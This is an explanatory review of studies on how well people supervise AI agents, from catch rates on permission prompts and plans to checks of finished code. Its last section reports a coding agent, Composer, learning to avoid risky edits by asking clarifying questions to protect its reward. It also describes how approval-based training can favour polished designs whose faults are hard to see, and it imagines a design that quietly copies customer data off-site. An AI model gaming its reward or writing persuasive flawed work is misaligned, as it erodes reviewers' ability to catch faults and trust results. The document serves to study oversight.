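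Participants in both small experiments caught far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. Their only task was to judge requests, the sessions were short, and 39% to 50% of the requests were bad. Hossain and colleagues warn that professionals who rarely see violations may behave differently, and recommend studies that vary how common violations are.

Yan's experiment offers a hint that making bad requests more common may not be enough to get people to catch them. For another 44 people, an AI model approved eight necessary actions and left the other ten for them to review, including all seven that went too far. They still blocked only 53.9% of the excessive actions. An eleven-minute session gives people little time to tire or get used to harmless requests, so the benefit of filtering might appear only in longer sessions.

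### Why people miss rare faults

Psychologists have studied two effects that could lower a reviewer's catch rate. Attention declines over time, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

Norman Mackworth studied sustained attention for Britain's Royal Air Force during the Second World War, because radar operators had to watch for faint signals over long shifts. In an experiment he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and pressed a button when it made a double jump, which happened rarely and at irregular intervals. Sessions typically lasted two hours. After about half an hour, people missed noticeably more of the jumps, a decline now called the vigilance decrement.

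A permission prompt stays on the screen until the developer answers, whereas someone watching Mackworth's dial who looks away at the wrong moment misses the double jump for good. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and the work of radiologists or airport screeners, who examine an image for as long as they choose. People still have trouble with rare targets even when their time is unlimited.

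Jeremy Wolfe and co-authors showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In simulated baggage screening, participants missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This prevalence effect can occur without fatigue.

The effect also seems to occur when experts do their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital practice over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed were found by all six.

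Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers. All the radiologists had agreed to take part, but in the clinic none reported recognising an added case, whereas in the laboratory they knew that every case was a test. Lack of motivation is still unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic, because the added cases there looked like real patients. This counts against the hope that a personal or professional stake would be enough to keep a reviewer alert.

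*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found that people demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but that rarity had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. Demanding more evidence is partly sensible, as the threshold formula in the previous section implies, but it becomes a problem when people respond to the rarity and give too little weight to the consequences of a mistake.

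In the meta-analysis, smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals published striking results more readily. The effect was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Developers rarely get such explicit feedback on an approval, so laboratory figures may overstate how much rarity affects them. But a long run of approvals after which nothing goes wrong may have a similar effect to explicit feedback.

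Task difficulty may also matter. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. If so, the rarity of clearly dangerous commands should do little to make people miss one they actually read. The 30% miss rates in the baggage and X-ray studies are also far below the 86% among Anthropic's testers. A likelier explanation than rarity is that many testers didn't read the prompt, or read it without understanding it. Unlike baggage screeners, whose job is to look for weapons, the testers were trying to get some coding done when the prompt interrupted them.

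*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from millions of searches by players of a smartphone game about airport screening, and its findings are closer to the testers' result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players saw illegal items of some kind much more often than that, so the rarity of the particular item seems to matter. Likewise, a developer who refuses an agent's unwanted installations every week may still be unprepared for a rare command that deletes a live database table.

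The prevalence effect has proved hard to reduce, though researchers have tried planting extra targets, as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

### Watching an agent instead of answering prompts

People do better in some forms of supervision. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 web pages, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data or an item the site adds to the basket unasked. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks on these pages by themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on the other eight by watching recordings of it. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

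Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. Their detailed figures are less favourable, with supervisors doing better in ten tasks and worse in two, while in the other four everyone avoided the manipulation either way. The largest gain was on the page with the ticked box, where 33% avoided the manipulation alone and 80% did so as supervisors. On a page that misled users into thinking they had to register, the share who avoided it fell from 40% to 25%. Each percentage comes from only about eleven people.

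The experiment compared people supervising an agent with people working alone, so the agent accounts for some of the supervisors' better results. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five are the better test of what the person adds. In them, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone.

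Much of the improvement came from participants ending the task early. They often did this when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and it counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they had not noticed it. Stopping may be a good policy on a manipulative page, but every page in the experiment contained a manipulation, so the results can't show how often the same caution would have stopped a safe task. Anthropic's experiment has the same gap, and here it could make the supervisors look better than they were.

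Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and often missed quick changes. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Someone supervising this way can notice when the agent does something unexpected, but would struggle to notice that a different choice would have been better.

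Even so, watching might work better than clicking through prompts, for several reasons. A watcher sees the steps in order and forms an idea of what should come next, so a surprising action stands out more than it would in an isolated prompt. The watchers also had no other job, while a developer is usually waiting to get back to the work the prompt interrupted. Operator asked for confirmation only occasionally, at steps such as placing an order, and participants almost always examined those requests before confirming them, perhaps because there were so few.

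The setting also helped, because most adults know what an online purchase should look like and the participants explained their decisions to a researcher after each task. They also answered questions about manipulative design each time, which may have made them more suspicious as the session went on, though this applied equally to the tasks they did alone. To separate these influences, an experiment would have to give the same people the same agent and the same faults, and vary only whether they watched or answered prompts. It would also need to last longer, because Tang and colleagues' sessions took only about an hour, including interviews that broke up the watching. Someone who supervises an agent all afternoon is in a situation much closer to that of Mackworth's observers at the dial.

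## Experiments on judging a proposed design

A developer who understands a permission prompt can usually tell what will happen if they allow it. A design is harder to judge because it describes work the agent hasn't done yet. The reviewer can compare the design with the original request, but whether the steps will work may depend on facts the design doesn't include or on choices the agent has yet to make.

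### Trusting and editing everyday plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 online participants a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit-card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one action. The four groups of participants differed in whether they could edit the plan, and in whether they approved or corrected every action or let the assistant run by itself.

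Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. One flawed plan put the two currency transactions the user wanted into a single step, so the assistant carried out only one of them. Participants could spot this because the tutorial had explained that each main step becomes one action.

For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce the correct outcome. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit, 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed plan and 3% to 19% distrusted each sound one, depending on the task and the group. The average was about 13% for both kinds of plan. If distrust counts as rejection, the catch rate about equals the false rejection rate and d′ is about zero. Participants did no better than this even though all three flawed plans were for the riskier tasks and people generally trusted plans less when they saw more risk.

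The participants' judgement was a little better than this suggests, because the quality of a plan was a poor predictor of the result. The flawed plan for the credit-card bill led to the right result 78% of the time when the assistant ran unaided, so people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome. The plan for the Japan trip earned full marks, but the unaided assistant got the trip right only 6% of the time. It usually failed by choosing an itinerary that didn't fit the request, a mistake no one could have foreseen from reading the plan. Across the experiment, about a third of the runs that started from a top-rated plan ended in the wrong result.

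Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing helped with the currency transactions. Nobody completed them correctly with the original plan, and 10% to 13% did after editing. But editing made all three sound plans worse on average. For the alarm task, the success rate fell from about 92% to 78%. The flawed plan for a television repair also got slightly worse. Participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, and some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have removed details the assistant needed. They may also have edited more than they would at work, since the experiment gave them an editor and a small bonus for every good plan.

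Approving each action made a clear difference only to the Japan trip, where the success rate rose from about 5% to only 23%. Across all six tasks, people who could step in at both stages succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for the fully automatic assistant and 47% for people who could only edit the plan. When He and colleagues left out the plans that editing had damaged, the group involved in both stages had the best or joint-best success rate in four of the six tasks. Involvement at either stage made the work more demanding and didn't make people's trust more accurate overall.

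### Checking, revising and liking a plan

People judge proposals more accurately when they are given all the information they need to check them. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 participants judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Anyone who follows the moves one by one can work out where each ball ends up. Half of the plans written by the language model GPT-4o were wrong, so someone who accepted them all would have scored 50%. Participants judged 76% of them correctly.

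Adding an explanation raised this to 88%, but the explanation told participants whether the plan was right and, if not, which move had failed, before they decided whether to accept it. Surprisingly, they still got 12% of their decisions wrong. The improvement is not evidence that an agent's own account of its plan would help a reviewer, because the agent may not know that the plan is wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of sending a plan back for revision. Participants chose which of two lines the model should rewrite the plan from, with no guarantee that the new version would be correct. They then judged 69% of the plans correctly, slightly fewer than without the revision, but their average trust in the planner was higher (4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85). The researchers suggest that people may have assumed the planner would correct itself and so read the new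 version less critically.

Neither difference was statistically significant, and the higher trust has a simpler possible explanation. Participants who gave the score of 3.85 had just learned whether the plan was right, and half the time it was wrong. Those who had asked for a revision were not told. The revision was also a weak form of feedback, because participants could say where to start again but not what was wrong. A developer at the web shop who writes "keep the invoices" gives the agent much more information and can look for that change in the next version. It is not known whether they would also reread the rest of the page.

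A reviewer's liking for a plan is also a poor guide to whether the plan will help. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 people answered multi-step questions using AI-written plans, and also compared plans and said which they preferred. They did about as well with the plans they disliked as with those they liked. Their preferences correlated with surface features, such as brevity and close resemblance to the question, that did not predict which plans helped. A coding agent that learned to write short pages echoing the developer's request might therefore win more approvals without producing better designs.

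### Research proposals before and after the work

A research proposal is an extreme case of a design because nobody knows in advance whether the method will work. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' scores for the same ideas before and after someone had carried them out. In an earlier study by the same researchers, experts rated written proposals for research on language models without knowing whether each came from a human researcher or an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the AI proposals higher scores.

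For the follow-up, 43 researchers each took on a randomly assigned proposal, 24 of them from the AI and 19 from people. They could change details, such as the test data, but not the method itself. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another group of 58 experts then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The average scores, out of ten, were:

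| | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Overall scores fell by almost two points for the AI ideas and about 0.6 for the human ideas. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The evidence that the AI ideas lost the advantage they had on paper is stronger than the evidence that they were worse.

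The experts' ratings of the proposals also barely indicated which individual ideas would turn out well. Overall scores before and after the work had a correlation of −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The ratings were little help even for the human proposals, whose average scores stayed roughly the same on most measures. These correlations are imprecise because there were few projects and different experts gave the two sets of scores, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

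Si and colleagues looked through the reviewers' comments for an explanation. Reviewers who saw only the proposals often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote of an AI proposal for reducing social bias, "This is pretty hard to predict," and thought it would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished work could see the results and also noticed weaknesses that the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked, such as high computing costs and a failure to compare the method with established ones.

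Some of the faults were in the proposals from the start. One AI idea relied on a dataset that does not exist, and another on two datasets that lacked the information it needed. The researchers who carried out the projects were bound to discover this because they had to use the data, but a reviewer who only reads a proposal can miss it unless they look up each dataset. The AI proposals were also less realistic about resources. Six called for human evaluators, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. The planned human evaluation had made at least one of these ideas seem more exciting on paper. Leaving out all six didn't change the main result.

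Adding account deletion to a web shop is much more predictable than research, so the drop after building would probably be smaller. The ideas also covered only one kind of research, new ways of prompting language models, and came from a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. But developers reviewing software designs could easily reason the same way as these reviewers. A developer may approve a design because it would be good if it worked, when the risk is that it won't. They could ask the agent to look up the facts the design depends on, or to try the most doubtful step on test data, before approving the rest.

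### Drafting the plan together

Another approach is to have the person help write the plan. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a Microsoft research prototype that lets the user edit an agent's plan before it starts and take over while it works. They expect joint planning to help when a request is ambiguous or when the user knows something the agent doesn't. For instance, a user shopping for a Microsoft laptop charger may know that Microsoft's site is the only official seller, while the agent plans to search Amazon.

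To measure the benefit, they had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test of AI assistants that involves browsing the web and reading files. The agent answered 30.3% correctly when working alone. Its score rose to 51.9% when the simulated user had a person's notes on how to solve each question, and to 42.6% when the simulated user had no notes but ran on a stronger model than the agent.

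The gain of about 22 percentage points can't all be attributed to plan review, because the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and gave the final answer itself if the agent failed to produce one. The user with the notes did so in 18% of tasks, which could account for much of the gain. The simulated user was a language model, which reads every plan it is given, so the test measures what a well-informed user could add if they always paid attention.

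Mozannar and colleagues then watched 12 people use the prototype for three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and working out whether an annual aquarium pass would save money. Participants often edited the plans, mostly to add their own preferences. Three were disappointed that the agent didn't adopt their changes, and five found the plans wordy or the steps overloaded. One said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them. The researchers didn't measure how often participants missed a bad plan.

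They also hope that a user who has approved a plan can supervise the work less closely. This is safe only if the agent follows the plan. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) tended to assume that it had when they reviewed its work.

In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) built a screen that shows the assumptions behind a coding agent's plan. It marks whether each assumption rests on existing code, an outside source, a test the agent will run later or nothing at all, and it lists what the agent couldn't inspect. One developer they interviewed had seen a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its own wiki. Another said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". Reviewers wouldn't find such constraints by reading the plan more slowly, but a list of what the agent couldn't inspect might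 prompt them to ask a colleague.

Felder and colleagues had 16 people plan two features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the usual plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of the features let users recover deleted bookmarks, much like the web shop's thirty-day grace period. With Waypoint, more of the participants' requests concerned what the software should do and how to test it, and fewer concerned how the agent presented the plan. They also took longer, felt more in control and were readier to accept the result. But the researchers didn't plant faults in the plans, so there is no way to tell whether that readiness was justified. In the experiment with the robot, people who had helped revise a plan were no better at judging it.

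### Faults planted in plans

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers planted one fault in each of three plans: a wrong step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a revision of council minutes, and irrelevant steps in a news summary. Each fault carried over into the draft. Participants wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether they had noticed the faults.

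Before giving their final verdict, one group of participants had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps, a second had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth only had to click to continue. The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty results. It did reliably better than the group that considered a failed or changed step, but not reliably better than the group that only clicked to continue.

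Even this modest result is in doubt, because two analyses contradict each other. In the simple comparison, the group that looked for assumptions was the most accurate, and people were less accurate on faulty tasks than on sound ones. In the second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, the four groups ranked in exactly the opposite order, and people were more accurate on the faulty tasks. One of the analyses may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Until this is resolved, the experiment can't show whether the questions helped.

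Participants could also see the draft, so the experiment didn't test only their judgment of plans. In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues found that only four read the plan first. Five concentrated on the draft, and three used the plan mainly for reference. People may pay less attention to a design when they can also see the finished work. If so, it helps to ask for approval before any work begins, when reviewers have only the design to read.

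In all these experiments with known faults, at least half of the plans by language models were flawed. Newer models make far fewer mistakes. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind He and colleagues' assistant, produced 51 faulty plans out of 200 for a set of benchmark questions, plus 16 that the software couldn't read. GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans and no unreadable ones. If reviewers miss rare faults in designs the way screeners miss rare targets in baggage and X-rays, they will miss a larger share of a newer model's bad plans. The remaining faults may also be harder to see, because the mistakes in that test were mostly in how steps were connected and what information passed between them, while the overall logic was usually sound.

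None of these experiments measured how often reviewers catch plans that would do serious harm. The faults they tested led to a missed transaction, a misplaced ball or a poor summary. A harmful design for the web shop might do everything the owner asked but also include a backup step that copies the customer table to a server outside the company. The design could be complete, well organised and likely to work, so a reviewer who checked only for those qualities would approve it. The experiments also didn't show one group a fault in a design and another group the same fault in the finished work. That comparison is needed to find out where people are more likely to catch the fault.

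## Experiments on checking finished work

A reviewer can run a finished implementation but not a design. A developer who wonders what account deletion does to the shop's invoices can delete a test account and look. This helps only if the developer thinks of the right thing to try.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Each participant received two pieces of correct code, two with a visible fault that made the checks fail, and two with a silent fault that the checks missed.

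Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### A fault that passes the checks

One task called for a function that takes a list of class times and merges any that overlap in the same room. If one class ends at 10:00 and the next begins at 10:00, they don't overlap and should stay separate. The agent's code merged them, because it compared the two times with "<=" (less than or equal to) where it needed "<" (less than). Three pairs of classes show when this matters:

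| First class | Second class | Correct result | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:30 | 10:00–11:00 | One slot, 9:00–11:00 | One slot, 9:00–11:00 |
| 9:00–10:00 | 10:30–11:30 | Two slots | Two slots |
| 9:00–10:00 | 10:00–11:00 | Two slots | One slot, 9:00–11:00 |

Only one participant in 12 fixed the mistake, which shows up only with a back-to-back pair. A programmer could try a dozen pairs like the first two and see nothing wrong. Rerunning the automatic checks wouldn't have helped, because the faulty code had already passed them, so they can't have tested a back-to-back pair. A careful reader could also have found the mistake by asking what the comparison does when the two times are equal.

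Nine in 12 participants fixed the fault in a billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A charge of 50 and a refund of 50 should leave a balance of zero, but the agent's code left 50. A sensible test could still miss this fault, because the code handled cancelled charges correctly. Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, so a different set of faults could easily have changed the average of 39%. Average confidence varied little, from 3.8 to 4.5 across the tasks.

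Automatic tests can also pass work that a project's developers would reject. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed the tests of a widely used coding benchmark.

### Where the checking stopped

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more than run the required checks, so few of the misses came from doing nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each attempt through its messages, test runs and edits. Their counts divide the 43 failures like this:

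| How far the participant got | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

General checking included rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. People take similar shortcuts in their daily work. One user whom the researchers interviewed beforehand looked at only a few functions. The four people who recognised the fault but couldn't fix it would have done better at an approval gate, where a reviewer can reject work without knowing how to fix it. Counting these four as having caught the fault raises the catch rate from 39% to 45%.

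Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes making the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading catches more faults. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62%, compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Judging reviewers by how much they type might therefore make the better ones look idle. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably predict who would find a fault.

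Programming skill predicted success. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If that holds up, people don't learn to check an agent's code just by using agents, which adds to Bainbridge's worry about supervisors who no longer do the work themselves.

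After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. The share of silent faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checking, but more of them produced evidence of the fault and understood it. Some of the gain may come from practice, and some from suspicion. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions", which was reasonable because two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty. A developer whose agent is usually right has less reason to be suspicious, and rarely learns of a missed fault so quickly.

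### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people more careful with the agent's next piece of work. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of the 11 that had a correct task in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly makes people more attentive and that a single success can undo the effect.

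The 11 attempts came from only six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for that. A bigger problem is that fading alertness doesn't explain the results very well. Participants who encountered the silent fault before that round's visible one fixed 39% of the silent faults. If a visible failure raised alertness and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. A correct answer soon after a failure may make people unusually trusting, or chance may have produced much of the gap. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent faults whether the round's visible failure came before or after.

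### Checking a web agent's answers

When an agent looks something up on the web, the user often can't judge the answer without knowing how the agent found it. Many web agents therefore show a trace, a record of their steps with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of these traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that lets users edit its plan.

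The first study used the pizza and aquarium tasks that Mozannar and colleagues had described earlier, and may draw on the same sessions. Ten of the 12 completed attempts to calculate the saving from an annual aquarium pass ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

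Participants found the traces long and repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back." Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. The trace could also mislead them. One participant believed a trace that listed three items as added to a food order, when the order contained only two of them.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary came with its own set of questions, which may account for some of the difference.

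Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because it can show that the agent opened the right page without showing that it misread the price there. But several participants felt lost when the specification separated the facts from the steps that had produced them, and they went back to the full trace more often.

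The third study tested an interface that joined the specification to the trace. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and a click took the reader to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four answers and the new interface for the other four.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
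| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging by the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new interface didn't raise the catch rate. Accuracy improved only because participants rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. With so few participants, even the time saving could be due to chance.

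The check marks probably contributed to the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. People who used Waypoint were also more willing to accept the result, and the Magentic-UI experiment gives reason to doubt that this was justified. Reviewers would be safer with check marks based on a source other than the agent, such as an independent test.

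### Checking a test instead of the code

A busy reviewer can ask for proof that the shop keeps its invoices, rather than read all the code. The proof might be an assertion, which is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. Here, it would state that there are as many invoices after the deletion as before. The reviewer then has to judge one line instead of 900, but could still judge it wrongly.

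Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and decided whether the assertion was correct. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with about 1.3 for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers judging ordinary permission prompts. The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

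One function returned the items that two lists share, listing each item once. The incorrect assertion worked on many inputs, but raised a false alarm if the first list contained a shared item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. As with the back-to-back classes, the fault shows up only if someone tests the unusual case.

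Explaining each assertion in plain language didn't help overall, even when the explanation was exact. People who read explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions were less accurate than those who read exact explanations, and more confident than those who had no explanation.

The programmers took 123 seconds on average when they recognised an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They didn't have to repair anything, so these times are better evidence than those in *Looks Fine to Me* that catching a fault takes longer. Forcing everyone to wait still might not help, because noticing something odd may be what slows people down. In a follow-up with ten programmers who thought aloud, most of those who worked through an example that broke the assertion did so to confirm a suspicion they already had.

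Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that more experienced programmers judged better, unlike Dissanayake and colleagues. The link with skill that Dissanayake and colleagues found may not be real, because it rests on a handful of beginners and experts. Another possibility is that skill helps people devise tests more than it helps them read a dense line of logic.

### AI authorship and the size of the change

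In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 65% of reviewers said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 11% said they trusted them more. This wariness should help if it leads reviewers to check more carefully.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. The researchers had also planted faults in the code. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it was labeled, as much as 60% longer for one 25-line passage. But their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length, which the researchers interpret as the same thoroughness. The researchers didn't score whether anyone found the faults, so the extra time may have achieved nothing.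 The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Seven participants made good use of this prompt by treating it as a list of requirements and checking the code against it, much as a reviewer can check a diff against an approved design.

A label can also change a reviewer's decision when the quality of the code gives no reason to change it. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 79 students and 14 professionals who chose between pairs of fixes for security holes. After each choice, the researchers told participants that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, and let them switch. In fact, AI models had written both fixes, and both had passed tests and a manual check. Most participants ignored the labels, but there was a tendency to switch to the fix labelled as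 human-written, and some participants admitted the bias.

None of this establishes whether people catch more faults when they believe the author is an AI. Any initial wariness may also fade. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that the rate at which 400 repeat reviewers approved agents' changes rose 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience.

The experiments also don't show how the catch rate depends on the size of a change, because none of them hid the same fault in both a short change and a long one. They typically used a single function or a file of about 80 lines, while the diff for account deletion has 900 lines in fifteen files.

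Records from real projects provide less direct evidence. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that changes of around ten files were the least likely to contain bugs discovered later, and that very small and very large changes were riskier. Reviewers paid less attention as changes grew. A large change also has more places for a bug, however good the reviewer is. Very small changes may give the reviewer too little context, as the paper suggests, but they may also include hurried repairs to code that was already fragile. Files that drew more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, so these records give little support for using comment counts to measure care.

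The content of a change may matter as much as its length. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that unrelated work in the same change can hide the important part. An agent that adds account deletion and also tidies the settings page should therefore submit the two separately. The paper also cites a finding that in 54% of reviews in the Mozilla project, reviewers missed bugs in the code they approved.

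## Experiments on training AI systems to win approval

In the experiments so far, a reviewer's decision affected only the work under review. A company can also use such decisions to train its AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a training program gives a model's behaviour a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If approval earns a reward, training favours the proposals that reviewers approve, which may not be the good ones.

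Suppose a coding agent can write its designs in a plain style or a polished one. The polished designs are bad more often, but their faults are harder to see. The reviewer approves 95% of good designs in each style.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Share of designs that are bad | 10% | 15% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Share of designs approved | 87.5% | 92.8% |
| Share of designs both bad and approved | 2% | 12% |

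Rewarding approval favours the polished style, even though reviewers approve six times as many bad designs when it is used. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, and the company sees its approval rate rise by about five points.

### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. This simplified reward does not depend on whether the accepted code was correct. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p),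 or p − 0.25, so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The company also trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to it, and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison of versions, this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied replies 3.13% less common. But *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it didn't write. In any one conversation, such a question could look like good judgement. The team noticed the problem only by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and then changed the reward.

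Reward hacking means exploiting a reward in a way its designers didn't want. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. This is true of faults that users notice, but the scheduling code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes could stay in a project for months and count as a success if no one noticed the error.

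### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

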